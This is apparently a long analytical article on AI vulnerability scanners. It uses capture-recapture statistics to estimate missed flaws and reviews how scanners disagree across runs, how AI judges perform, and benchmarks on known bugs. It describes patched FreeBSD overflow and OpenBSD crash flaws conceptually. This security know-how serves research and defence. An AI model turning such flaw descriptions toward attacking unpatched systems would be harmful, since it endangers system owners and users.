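In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared such estimates with known totals. They used lists of the defects that software professionals at NASA had found in eight requirements documents, including a 17-page cash machine specification with 29 defects. They ran several versions of the method on every possible group of two inspectors, then three, and so on.

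The estimates usually came out too low. With three inspectors, the typical error was more than 27%, even for the version the researchers judged best. With four or five, it fell to between 5% and 16%, and the researchers advised against using the method with fewer than four. Echo has only three lists, so any estimate from them is rough.

### About 296 findings, of which 121 turned up

The estimate below is an original calculation from Echo's counts, not a figure that Echo has published. Since Echo has not released each model's total, the calculation treats the models as equally good and uses averages:

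- The three lists have 143 entries, or 47.67 per model.
- Each of the 20 findings on two lists is shared by one pair of models, and the finding on all three lists is shared by all three pairs. That makes 23 shared findings across three pairs, or 7.67 per pair.
- N = 47.67 × 47.67 / 7.67, or about 296.

On this estimate, each model reported about 16% of all possible findings, and the three together missed about 175. Even if they had missed nothing, the average list would have covered only 39% of the 121 findings they reported together.

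The statistician Anne Chao devised estimators for cases where most items turn up only once or twice. With three lists, one of them estimates the number of missed items as f1² / (3 × f2), where f1 is the number of items on exactly one list and f2 the number on exactly two. For Echo this gives 100² / (3 × 20), or about 167 missed findings, for a total of about 288. The two results are close because both methods use almost the same information, so Chao's figure does not independently confirm the other.

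Thelin, Petersson and Runeson argue in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (2002) that a range is more informative than a single number. For Echo, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 220 to 425, even if every assumption holds.

### Chance or speciality

If 296 findings were available and each model had an independent 16% chance of making each one, about 101 would appear on one list, 19 on two and 1.2 on all three. The actual counts in Echo were 100, 20 and 1. Models with identical abilities could produce this low overlap if each found only a small, random part of a large pool, so the overlap does not show that each model has its own speciality.

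Mitchell reads the results as a sign that different AI systems may steer people towards different weaknesses. They may, but three runs of one model could give the same counts. If a run has a chance p of finding any given flaw, the chance that all three runs find it is p³, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)³. Of the flaws found at least once, the share found every time is therefore

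p³ / (1 − (1 − p)³)

The table gives this share for several values of p, along with the share that only one run finds.

| Chance that a run finds a given flaw | Found by only one run | Found by all three |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 83% | 1% |
| 50% | 43% | 14% |
| 80% | 10% | 52% |
| 90% | 3% | 73% |

The first row matches Echo's result. The last two rows show how large a share of the flaws a model has to find on each run before three runs mostly agree. Even a model that finds 80% of the flaws on each run would report only about half of its combined findings in all three runs.

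The close match with Echo's counts is weaker evidence for the calculation than it looks. The calculation adjusts two numbers, the size of the pool and the chance of finding each flaw, to fit three counts. That leaves only the third count to test it, and anywhere from zero to three findings shared by all three lists would have been unsurprising.

Quite different assumptions fit just as well. Suppose the code contains 180 flaws in three equal groups, such as crashes, injection flaws and data leaks, and each model finds 60% of the flaws in the one group it specialises in but only 10% of the rest. Or suppose the models have no specialities but the flaws differ in difficulty, so that each model has a 25% chance of finding each of 125 easier flaws and a 5% chance of finding each of 350 harder ones.

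| Assumption | Flaws in the code | On one list | On two | On all three | Missed by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal models, equal flaws | 296 | 101 | 19 | 1.2 | 175 |
| Each model has a speciality | 180 | 100 | 20 | 1.1 | 58 |
| Easier and harder flaws | 475 | 100 | 20 | 2.0 | 353 |
| Echo's counts | unknown | 100 | 20 | 1 | unknown |

Echo's counts are compatible both with strong specialities and with none, so they cannot be used to tell these cases apart, even though the third has six times as many missed flaws as the second.

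### What pushes the estimate up or down

The assumption that the code did not change between searches clearly holds, because all three models read the same version. The other assumptions are doubtful, and violating them could make the estimate too high or too low, depending on the assumption.

The estimate of 296 is too high if the models contributed unequal numbers of entries. If Mythos, which led overall, had 80 of the 143 entries, GPT-5.6 Sol 40 and GLM-5.3 23, the same number of shared findings would imply a pool of about 259, a modest reduction for such a large difference between the models.

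Differences in how hard flaws are to find make the estimate too low, and probably matter more. Easy flaws appear on several lists, which makes it look as if few remain, while hard ones are missed. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that the method underestimates the remaining faults when its assumptions fail. According to Briand and colleagues, the inspectors in that study looked for spelling and grammar errors in a text, so the problem is not limited to code.

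The estimate covers only flaws that this set-up had some chance of finding. There may be others that none of the three models could find, either because Echo's harness never told an agent to look for a certain class of attack or because the models learned from similar material and so miss the same flaws. The overlap can't show how many of these there are.

Pooling the three projects could make the estimate too low or too high. For example, if two projects have 100 flaws each and two models both find 50% of the flaws in the first and 10% in the second, each model reports 60 flaws and they share 26, which gives an estimate of 138 instead of the true 200. If one model instead finds 10% in the first and 50% in the second, they share only 10 and the estimate rises to 360. Echo's results may contain both errors, since GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project. Separate counts for each project would remove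 most of this problem.

False positives usually make the estimate of real flaws too high. If the untested findings were wrong as often as the severe ones that Echo tested, about 29 of the 121 would be false. If those 29 each appeared on only one list, removing them would cut the estimate to 188. If they were spread evenly over the three kinds of overlap, the estimate would be 225. Removing them could even raise the estimate if most were on two lists, which is possible because models sometimes make the same mistake.

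The estimate is also very sensitive to matching errors, because it depends on only 23 shared findings. If Echo missed ten matches between findings on different lists, the corrected estimate would be 207. If it wrongly merged five pairs of separate flaws, the estimate would be 379. Echo could narrow this range by having a second team merge the reports without seeing the first team's decisions.

The figure of 296 therefore suggests that more searching would turn up more findings, but it is not a count of the vulnerabilities to be found in these libraries. On the equal-model estimate, a fourth list of average length would contain about 28 new findings, some of them false positives, whether it came from a new model or another run of one already used.

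### Bug finders before AI

Low overlap between bug finders long predates language models. In 2004 Rutar, Almazan and Foster ran four automatic tools on five medium-sized programs for *A Comparison of Bug Finding Tools for Java*. Three of the tools looked for null dereferences, a common error in which a program tries to use an object that does not exist. ESC/Java gave 9,120 warnings of this kind, JLint 449 and FindBugs 18. Because these counts differ so much, JLint and FindBugs together could have matched at most about 5% of ESC/Java's warnings.

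The tools differed so much because their designers made different trade-offs. ESC/Java often assumed that an object might be missing unless the programmer had added a note saying otherwise. FindBugs left many uncertain cases unreported to avoid false alarms. Similar differences in how readily AI models report possible flaws could lower the overlap between them, although Echo's filter removes some of the excess reports.

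Even tools with a rule for the same mistake did not always catch it in the same places. FindBugs found three uses of a faulty pattern for sharing data between threads, and the researchers confirmed all three by hand. PMD, the fourth tool, had a check for this pattern but missed all three because other code mixed in with the pattern kept the check from recognizing it.

The number of warnings per class, a unit of Java code, was only weakly related from one tool to another, although the researchers had expected the tools at least to flag the same problem areas. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.33, where 0 means the counts were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together. However, the researchers checked only a few dozen warnings by hand, so much of the disagreement may have been over false positives.

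PVS-Studio (2014), which sells a code analyser, compared its product with the open-source analyser Cppcheck and found that only 6% of the errors appeared on both lists. The company had an interest in showing that its product found errors the free alternative missed. Still, its figure is close to the roughly 9% of combined findings that an average pair of Echo's models shared. The figure of one in 121 looks more extreme partly because three tools have to agree.

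A test on known bugs avoids the problem of false positives. Habib and Pradel (2018), in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, ran three static analysers on 15 Java projects with 594 known bugs and checked by hand whether each apparent match was real. The tools mostly found different bugs. Together they missed 95.5% of the 594, according to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), so at least one tool found about 27. Some of the missed bugs were specific to a program's purpose and matched none of the patterns the tools looked for, so overlap between the tools could not have revealed that those bugs existed.

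A static analyser normally gives the same warnings every time it runs on the same code, so disagreement between these tools must come from their rules and methods. AI models may also disagree by chance. Cloudflare saw more agreement than Echo's result would suggest. Other leading models in its harness found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" as Mythos Preview. Cloudflare gives no figure, and its repeated runs may have raised the agreement. If each of Echo's models had an independent 16% chance of finding each flaw on every run, five runs per model would raise the share that all three found from 1% to about 21%.

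Echo could separate chance from speciality by running each model a second time. If the models have no specialities, two runs of the same model should share about eight of their 48 findings, as two different models do now. If they specialise as strongly as in the table's second row, the two runs should share about 23. A second GLM-5.3 run on all three projects would cost about $22.

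## Scanners that disagree with themselves

Echo ran each model only once per project, but other groups have repeated their runs. One is Contrast Security, whose products watch running applications for attacks. Its May 2026 paper, *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, compares three AI scanners with one another and then with their own earlier results.

### Three scanners on one Java application

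Two of the scanners ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in different harnesses. The simple scanner gave the model basic security checks and let it work through the code, as an analyst might in a side project. The multi-agent scanner used agents that each looked for one class of vulnerability. The third scanner, the beta version of Claude Security, ran on the more expensive Claude Opus 4.7.

All three searched the same 50,000-line Java application. It had already gone through years of automated scans, yearly penetration tests and bug bounties, so most of the easy flaws were probably gone, as in Echo's libraries. The scanners reported 59 distinct findings. Of these, 42 came from only one scanner, 14 from two, and 3 (5%) from all three. The overlap is 29%, compared with 17% for Echo's models.

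The harness alone can change a model's findings. When Contrast measured costs on this application, the simple scanner returned 36 findings for $3 and the multi-agent scanner returned 8 for $50, although both ran on Sonnet 4.6. Claude Security returned 19 for $236. The gap between 36 and 8 is probably not due to chance, because the simple scanner's totals barely changed when Contrast repeated its runs.

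The two clearest real flaws were a way around an authorisation check and an insecure direct object reference, which lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. The multi-agent scanner and Claude Security found both, and the simple scanner found neither. The two scanners that agreed used different models, and the simple scanner disagreed with the one that shared its model. Two flaws are too few to support a general conclusion, and the simple scanner might have caught one of them on another run.

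Some of Contrast's counts are inconsistent. Its overlap figures imply 42 + 28 + 9 = 79 entries on the three lists, but the lists have 36, 8 and 19 findings, for a total of 63. If 59 of those 63 entries are distinct findings, at most four findings could be shared, not 17. Contrast may have measured cost and overlap in different runs, or pooled several runs for the overlap, but its post doesn't explain the discrepancy. The one-page summary of Contrast Security's later report, *AppSec Overflow 2026* (2026), repeats the 5% without the counts behind it and presents it as a general finding about AI scanners. The 5% comes from one application, and an unknown number of the 59 findings were false.

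Contrast also has a reason to stress the disagreement, since it sells tools that collect evidence from running applications. Its post recommends "runtime visibility" as the missing piece, and its founder, Jeff Williams, argued for such evidence when asked about inconsistent scanners in TechNadu's *Finding More Vulnerabilities Won’t Fix AppSec’s Biggest Challenge*.

### The same scanner, three times

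Contrast then repeated the scans on the same code. The simple scanner reported 45, 47 and 47 findings in three runs, but only 6 of about 35 distinct findings (17%) appeared in all three, and about half appeared in just one. An Opus-based scanner reported 32, 36 and 28 findings, and 7 of about 28 (25%) appeared in all three runs.

The post also doesn't explain how a run can have 47 findings when there are only 35 distinct findings in total. Contrast may have merged repeated reports within each run. If so, the simple scanner made about 20 distinct findings per run and reported each a little over twice on average. Or Contrast may have compared only some of the findings, such as the severe ones.

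If the percentages are right, the three-run formula gives the simple scanner about a 53% chance of making any given finding on each run, and the Opus-based scanner about 62%. The simple scanner's figure is based on only 35 findings, so it could easily be anywhere from 40% to 68%.

If the three different scanners had varied no more than three runs of the simple one, all three would have reported about 10 of the 59 findings. They shared only 3, which suggests that the scanners differed by more than chance. But both samples are small, and a scanner that reports very little, as the multi-agent one did in the cost test, limits how many findings all three can share.

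The gap is wider for Echo's models. On average, two of them shared 16% of their findings, while two runs of the simple scanner shared about half. If each of Echo's models reproduced its own findings as consistently as that scanner, two runs of one model would share about 24 of their 48 findings, compared with the eight that two different models shared.

### Reruns of two models that Echo tested

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 more than once. They tested 24 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that runs the model), each twice, on a program that passes requests to AI models. Both work at Georgian, an investment firm, and they used an open-source harness from another company, Vercel. They merged the findings and counted only those that further review and testing confirmed.

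| Model | First run | Second run | In both runs | Shared part of an average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 101 | 89 | 70 | 74% |
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 68% |

At these rates, two runs of one model in Echo's test would share 33 to 35 of 48 findings. The real number is probably lower, because Vercel's harness uses pattern matching to pick suspicious files before sending agents to them, so both runs start from the same files. False positives may also recur less often than real flaws, and Echo's 121 findings include some. Even so, the repeat rate would have to be much lower for chance alone to explain Echo's low overlap.

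### A second model or a second run

*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) reports a different result. It describes a tool that turns fixes for past vulnerabilities into rules, lists the places in a program that match a rule, and asks a model to judge each place. In ten runs on Pillow, a Python image library, using OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini, the tool considered the same 8,115 places every time.

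Each GPT-5 mini run reported between 125 and 147 findings, and the ten runs together reported 243 different ones. On average, one run contained 79% of another's findings. Wu and colleagues then ran other models once each on the same places. A GPT-5 mini run contained 78% of GPT-5.5's findings, 78% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 72% of GPT-5.6 Luna's. Switching to one of these models therefore changed the results little more than running GPT-5 mini again.

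The most likely reason IBM's result differs from Echo's is that IBM's tool selects which code to examine and what to look for, so the model only has to judge whether that code is faulty. Echo's models had to search for flaws themselves. The two that missed the crash in the npm package had not opened the code or were looking for something else, and neither mistake could happen in quite the same way in IBM's test.

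Models can still disagree widely about code they have all read. On the same 8,115 places, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 8 findings and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 36, while GPT-5 mini averaged 134. IBM did not test any of these findings by running the code, so the longer lists may contain more false positives.

The IBM experiment is also relevant to whether a team should pay for a second model or run the first one again. One GPT-5.6 Sol run cost $869 and reported 121 findings. Five GPT-5 mini runs would have cost about $805 and together reported about 208 distinct findings on average. This favours repeating a cheap model, at least when the harness has narrowed the task this much. It also favours IBM's own design, which is meant to work with cheap models. When Wu and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex security harness ten times on the same version of Pillow, its findings recurred much less often.

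The ten runs also show a weakness in the three-run formula. An average run made 55% of the 243 findings. If every finding had been equally likely, fewer than one would have appeared in all ten runs, but 56 did. Only about one would have appeared in exactly one run, but 55 did. Some findings were close to certain and others were rare, so the 53% for Contrast's scanner is best read as an average over findings with very different chances of appearing. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, which tested 50 models ten times each on 50 known flaws, also found more variation than equal chances would produce.

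### Which findings come back

If real flaws recur across runs and false ones don't, a team could filter out the false ones simply by rerunning the model. Some evidence for this comes from Snyk, which sells a conventional code scanner. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript projects and compared the results with those of Snyk's scanner. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, 80 appeared only once and 22 appeared in all five.

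Part of this difference comes from the scoring. A model got credit for a finding on Snyk's list if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong file. For findings outside the list, the file and line had to match from one run to the next. A model that described the same flaw each time but pointed to a different line would count as consistent only if the flaw was on Snyk's list.

A finding can also recur in every run and still be false. In one project, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The function they flagged only printed the query and returned an empty list, so there was no database to attack. In another project, all 25 runs also reported an SQL injection, but this one was probably real, and Snyk's scanner had missed it.

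Smaller tests also found large swings between runs:

- Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* reports 3, 6 and 11 distinct findings from three identical runs on one application. Semgrep sells a code scanner.
- Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that this older relative of Echo's Mythos model gave different numbers of issues and different severities for the same prompt. Tenable sells security products and recommends keeping conventional tools for audits.
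- eugeneorlov, in *Claude Security Stochastic Analysis*, describes ten runs of Claude Security on a deliberately vulnerable practice application. The eight valid runs produced 204 distinct findings, none of which appeared in every run.

The last result is far more extreme than Contrast's 25%. A stricter rule for matching findings could explain much of the difference, since each reworded report might then count as a new finding.

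### The same model with other instructions

SRLabs' June 2026 comparison of four models, discussed earlier, produced a figure similar to Echo's. Of the 53 categories of vulnerability that at least one model found, only 2 were found by all four. Two models can find different flaws in the same category, so agreement on individual flaws may have been even lower.

Other features of the test also lowered agreement. SRLabs ran Gemma 4 on only one of the two applications, so the four models could not all agree on a category that occurred only in the other. It also gave the models different instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 got a general directive and chose its own files, while Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 got six small tasks with exact file paths. The categories had not been validated, so some may rest on false positives. The figure of 2 in 53 is therefore weak evidence of how the models would compare under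 equal conditions.

The effect of the instructions is clearer. When SRLabs scanned a financial web application with several smaller prompts instead of one long one, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 22 findings to 43, GLM-5 from 28 to 54, and Gemma 4 from 12 to 17. These are raw counts, but Claude's increase was larger than the gap between Claude and GLM-5 under either set of instructions.

SRLabs also had two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, write the prompts that Qwen3.6 then followed. With Opus's broader prompts, Qwen reported that outsiders could stuff the ballot in a voting application, which it never reported with Fable's prompts. With Fable's prompts, Qwen found some known, difficult bugs that it otherwise missed. SRLabs ran its experiments only twice, so some of these differences could be ordinary variation between runs. The company sells code reviews, and its conclusion supports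 a service in which a local model reads the client's code and a cloud model only plans the work.

Better instructions help some models more than others. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a minimal prompt with one that listed types of vulnerability and explained how to avoid false positives. The detailed prompt raised GLM-5.1's confirmed flaws per run from about 31 to 72, but GPT-5.5's only from 80 to 87. Echo's shared harness may likewise have brought some models much closer to their best performance than others, so a different harness could reduce the disagreement.

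### Models as judges

When a scanner's findings change from run to run, a team might ask models to sort the real ones from the false ones. Contrast Security tested this on 523 findings that Claude had produced. Claude first judged the findings by itself. Then Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 voted on them independently, with a further step to settle disagreements.

| Judge | Confirmed as real | Needs more analysis | Remainder |
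|---|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 1.1% (about 6) | 73% | 26% |
| Panel of three models | 14.9% (about 78) | 57% | 28% |

Contrast's security engineers reviewed the panel's results and judged that half of the findings that got through were false. If this refers to the 78 findings the panel confirmed, about 39 were real, and the panel was clearly more useful than Claude alone, which confirmed only about six. But the panel left more than half of the 523 findings undecided.

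The test can't show whether the improvement came from using different models, because Contrast added two models and a vote at the same time. It could have separated the two effects by having Claude judge every finding three times and putting those verdicts to the same vote. Claude's three verdicts might also have differed, since its searches vary so much from run to run.

A judge can sometimes settle the question by reading the code closely. A separate scan of 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. In one of them, the simple scanner reported a Critical SQL injection in a function that inserts a name into a database query. The name was a fixed value in the program, so no attacker could change it. A judge that sees only the suspicious line could easily confirm this false finding.

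Strict judges make the opposite mistake and reject real flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model review its own findings and later checked what a dozen of the models had rejected. Those models had rejected about 10% of the confirmed bugs they had found, counting ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected about 2% and GLM-5.3 about 13%. When two models find the same flaw, such a review can remove it from one model's list and leave it on the other's, as Echo's filter can.

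## Tests on known flaws

Repeated runs show that a single scan misses some flaws the same model can find, but they do not show what share of all the flaws in the code it misses. To measure that share, testers need code whose flaws have already been listed. With such a list, they can also show the model the code containing a flaw it missed and ask again. The answer helps them tell whether the model originally failed to examine that code or examined it without recognizing the flaw.

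### How much one model misses

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) covers one class of flaw, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR), which lets a user open someone else's records. Reviewers had manually checked 275 possible IDORs in four codebases and judged 144 real. The table shows eight of the 17 setups that Semgrep ranked.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Cost per run |
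|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.8% | 34.5% | $3.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% | $2.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 24.7% | $9.38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% | $4.29 |
| Claude Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% | not given |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.3% | 11.7% | $5.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% | $0.17 |

Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws. Its precision was 80%, so it must have reported about 25 IDORs in all. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest precision and the lowest recall of the 17 set-ups.

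Mythos's low rank is less reliable than it looks. Semgrep published the test on 25 August 2026, a week before the release of the Mythos 5.1 model that Echo used. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's Claude Security, which looks for many classes of flaw at once. It also used an AI judge to score Mythos but a fixed matching rule to score the other models.

The recall figures don't all seem to use the same list of flaws, either. GLM-5.2 cost $4.29 a run and $0.23 per real flaw, so it found 19, one fewer than Mythos. If that is 16.0% of the list, the list had about 119 flaws, not 144. The costs for GPT-5.6 Luna also suggest a list of about 119. Against all 144, GLM-5.2's recall would be 13.2%, just below that of Mythos instead of above it.

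Scores also varied considerably between Semgrep's posts. *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, from 14 August, gave Claude Opus 5 a recall of 58.8%, while a post eleven days later gave it 38.2%. Semgrep says that its choice of matching rule changed the results enough for it to start rerunning the tests. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but it is much safer to say that most of them miss well over half of these flaws.

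The harness mattered more than the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses, and in the worst one it fell below that of Mythos. The best result in any custom harness was 72.2%, nearly twice the best for a model with just a prompt. Semgrep sells such a harness, so it gains from this conclusion. But its *3.5x more true positives* also reports that a better prompt roughly doubled the recall of the Opus and GPT models used for comparison, which makes Semgrep's product look less impressive.

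Recall also depends on the class of flaw. Appen's *Security Benchmark* tested 21 models, which on average found 87% of the hardcoded secrets, such as passwords left in the code, and 81% of the template injections. Both leave a recognisable pattern in the text. An insecure direct object reference (IDOR) usually doesn't, because it may look like an ordinary database lookup that lacks a check on who is asking. To notice the missing check, a reader has to know who should be allowed to see the record.

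A model can also miss flaws because it is reluctant to report them. Fluid Attacks, which sells code scanning, tested five set-ups on 200 code snippets, half with real vulnerabilities and half that only looked risky. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code raised almost no false alarms but missed more than 90% of the real flaws. The company's own scanner, using GPT-5 mini, caught 72% but raised more false alarms. The agents had far less code to search than in a whole project. They may have failed to see the flaws, or seen them and judged them too uncertain to report.

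A model might miss most of the listed flaws and still find real ones that the reviewers overlooked. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* accounts for this when measuring precision. It compares each model's reports with 231 known findings in an open-source code base, and a second model judges whether any other reported flaws are real.

### What extra runs add

In August 2026 the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The test used 11.7 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), or about 12 million per attempt. Pooling each model's three runs "substantially improved coverage for most models", according to PentesterLab (2026), a site that teaches security testing.

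Pooling several runs of a model adds more when the runs miss different flaws. If a model has an independent 50% chance of finding each of 32 flaws in each run, one run finds 16 on average and three runs together find 28. If it finds the same 16 every time, the second and third runs add nothing.

Real models fall between these extremes. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's reruns, two pooled runs of GPT-5.6 Sol found 26% more confirmed flaws than its average single run, and two of GLM-5.3 found 32% more. Contrast's scanners, whose runs overlapped less, would presumably gain more from pooling.

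A single run on only 32 flaws is also a poor way to rank models. A model that finds 16 of them could have a true recall anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so another that finds 20 might be no better.

Extra runs also add false positives, and for some models these noticeably lower precision. Suppose two models each find 19 real flaws in a first run and six more in a second. The first model adds one false report per run, ending with 25 real findings and two false ones. The second adds 19 false reports and then 15 more, ending with 25 real findings and 34 false ones. Recall rises equally for both, but precision falls from 50% to 42% for the second model and only from 95% to 93% for the first.

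Ethiack's *Strategy is Key* tested seven leading models on penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and found that models with high precision gained the most from repeated runs. Claude Opus 5, with a precision of about 95%, led before and after pooling. DeepSeek V4 Pro found many vulnerabilities but also reported many false ones.

A team can also spend the same money on more runs of a cheaper model. In *Move over, Mythos*, Durnas reports that eight agents running GPT-5.4-mini beat one running the larger GPT-5.5 "in some cases" in Aikido's internal tests, at about the same cost. That wording doesn't show how often the eight agents lost, and Aikido sells a service that runs many agents. Still, the result is consistent with IBM's repeated runs of GPT-5 mini and with the arithmetic above. A model with a recall of 20% per run would need only three independent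 runs to overtake a single run of a model with 45%.

### Three tests of the same two flaws

None of this shows whether a model missed flaws because it didn't see the relevant code or because it didn't understand it. Some of the best evidence comes from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described several old flaws the model had found. Other companies then tested whether models already on the market could find them too. Those models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, have since had several successors, so their scores are out of date. The tests are still useful because they gave models the same flaws with different amounts of help.

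The first flaw was in FreeBSD, an operating system, in code that checks who is making a request to a file-sharing service. The code sets aside 128 bytes of memory and fills 32 of them with a header, which leaves 96. It then copies in the sender's credential without checking that it fits. A credential can be up to 400 bytes long, so the copy can run up to 304 bytes past the end of that memory and overwrite the address that the processor will jump to next. An attacker who controls that address can take over the machine.

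The second flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had been there for 27 years and is much harder to see. When data goes missing on a network connection, the receiver reports which parts have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD did not check that a reported part began within the data it had sent. Its comparisons also gave wrong answers for positions about two billion apart, so an attacker could choose a position that passed two mutually exclusive tests. The code would then delete every gap on the list and try to attach a new one to an entry that no longer existed, crashing the system.

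AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and patch flaws, gave models the most help. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Fort, showed eight models only the faulty FreeBSD function, explained where the function's data came from and asked them to assess the code. All eight found the overflow, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

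A reader on the social network X then tried one of the models on the repaired function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with six models, three times each, and only six of the 18 answers correctly identified the repaired code as safe. Most of the wrong answers rested on the claim that a negative length could pass the new check, which is impossible because the code stores the length as a type that has no negative values.

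This weakens the eight-out-of-eight result, because a program that labeled every function vulnerable would also have found the flaw. Most of these models came close to doing that. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was right about both versions every time.

The models disagreed about the OpenBSD function even though they were given its code. GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole attack and proposed essentially the fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Kimi K2's analysis was mostly complete, while Qwen3 32B called the code robust. The prompts contained hints, such as a suggestion to think about numbers that wrap around, so the models might have done worse without them.

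Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test that gave the models less help. Vidoc, which also sells security tools, named the faulty file but not the function. It had the model divide the file into chunks, then assigned a separate agent to each. The FreeBSD function was chunk 30 of 42. The agents could read other files to check their ideas.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the FreeBSD flaw in all three of their runs. Both also found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library that accepted a forged certificate if its name and key identifier matched those of a trusted one. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 found it in none. This suggests a difference between the models on that flaw, but six runs is a small sample. If the models were equally good at finding it, one of them would still have all three successes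 10% of the time.

Neither model fully reproduced the flaws in FFmpeg, a media library, or wolfSSL, another cryptography library. In the closest wolfSSL run, the model found the right function and identified a missing check, but it attributed the danger to a wrong length. The flaw was that the code accepted a type of hash (a short fingerprint of the data) that did not suit the key.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave the models the least help. It gave each of five models the whole file and asked it to find the vulnerability, eight times per model, then ran the same test with only the faulty function. The table compares the results for the two models that Vidoc also used. Its first row covers AISLE, which tested different models.

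| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD | OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | The function, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
| Semgrep | The function | Opus 4.6: 8 of 8 runs; GPT-5.4: 8 of 8 | Opus 4.6: 8 of 8; GPT-5.4: 6 of 8 |
| Vidoc | The file, one chunk per agent | Opus 4.6: 3 of 3; GPT-5.4: 3 of 3 | Opus 4.6: 3 of 3; GPT-5.4: 0 of 3 |
| Semgrep | The file, all at once | Opus 4.6: 0 of 8; GPT-5.4: 2 of 8 | Opus 4.6: 0 of 8; GPT-5.4: 0 of 8 |

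The companies graded differently. For the OpenBSD function, the Semgrep row counts runs that identified at least two of the flaw's three parts, and only one run by Opus 4.6 identified all three. For whole files, the row counts runs that named the right function as the main finding. Grading alone can't explain such a large change within the same models. They could recognise most of each flaw when they saw the function by itself, but they seldom chose that function from a full file.

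### Why a whole file is harder

Part of the difficulty is that a file contains many suspicious places, while Semgrep asked for "the vulnerability", in the singular. In seven of eight runs on the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 found the flaw in the right function but ranked it second, after something else. A harness that collects every suspicion and checks each one would have kept it.

Vidoc's chunks solve the problem in another way, by giving each part of the file to an agent that sees only that part. This takes 42 searches instead of one. If each of the 41 chunks without the known flaw had a 10% chance of producing a false alarm, the file would produce about four false alarms. AISLE's test of the repaired function suggests that the rate could be far higher for some models and some code. Vidoc spent less than $30 to scan each file. At a similar price, scanning a project with 1,000 files would cost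 up to $30,000, so a person or a program has to choose which files to scan.

None of the three tests included that choice, since Vidoc and Semgrep both named the file. Semgrep objected that AISLE's hints had done the searching for the model. Fort replied that a well-built harness does this anyway, by splitting the code and steering the model to promising parts. He then built a simple scanner that goes through a whole code base without hand-picked snippets, and *System Over Model* reports that the scanner detected the FreeBSD flaw.

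clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* independently tried to repeat this with two weaker, open-weight models, running Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files. The results were less clear. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a re-run cast doubt on that finding. Even when a scanner checks every file, whether it finds a flaw therefore depends partly on chance.

An independent programmer got a similar result with nine other flaws that Mythos had found. In *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, the programmer gave each model one attempt at each flaw and told it only which file to examine. The leading models that finished the test found four of the nine. But several models could identify all nine when the programmer pointed them to the flaw and told them what to look for.

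This gap provides less evidence about recognition than it seems to, because the programmer had kept only flaws that Claude Opus could explain when shown them, which excluded any flaw that no model understood. It does show that a model that can understand a flaw may still fail to find it, even with the right file open.

### No model wins everywhere

The tests give little evidence that any one model is better than the rest at every step, so they give a team little reason to buy a single model and ignore overlap. GPT-OSS-120b did best on AISLE's two operating-system flaws, but it failed an easy exercise that a smaller version of the same model passed.

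Fort gave more than 25 models a short Java program that appears to put a visitor's text into a database query. The program puts a fixed word, the visitor's text and a second fixed word in a list. It then removes the first item and takes the second of the remaining two, which is a fixed word, so the visitor's text never reaches the query. Several small models followed the list correctly, while many larger ones wrongly reported an SQL injection. Fort ran the original test in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 later passed it.

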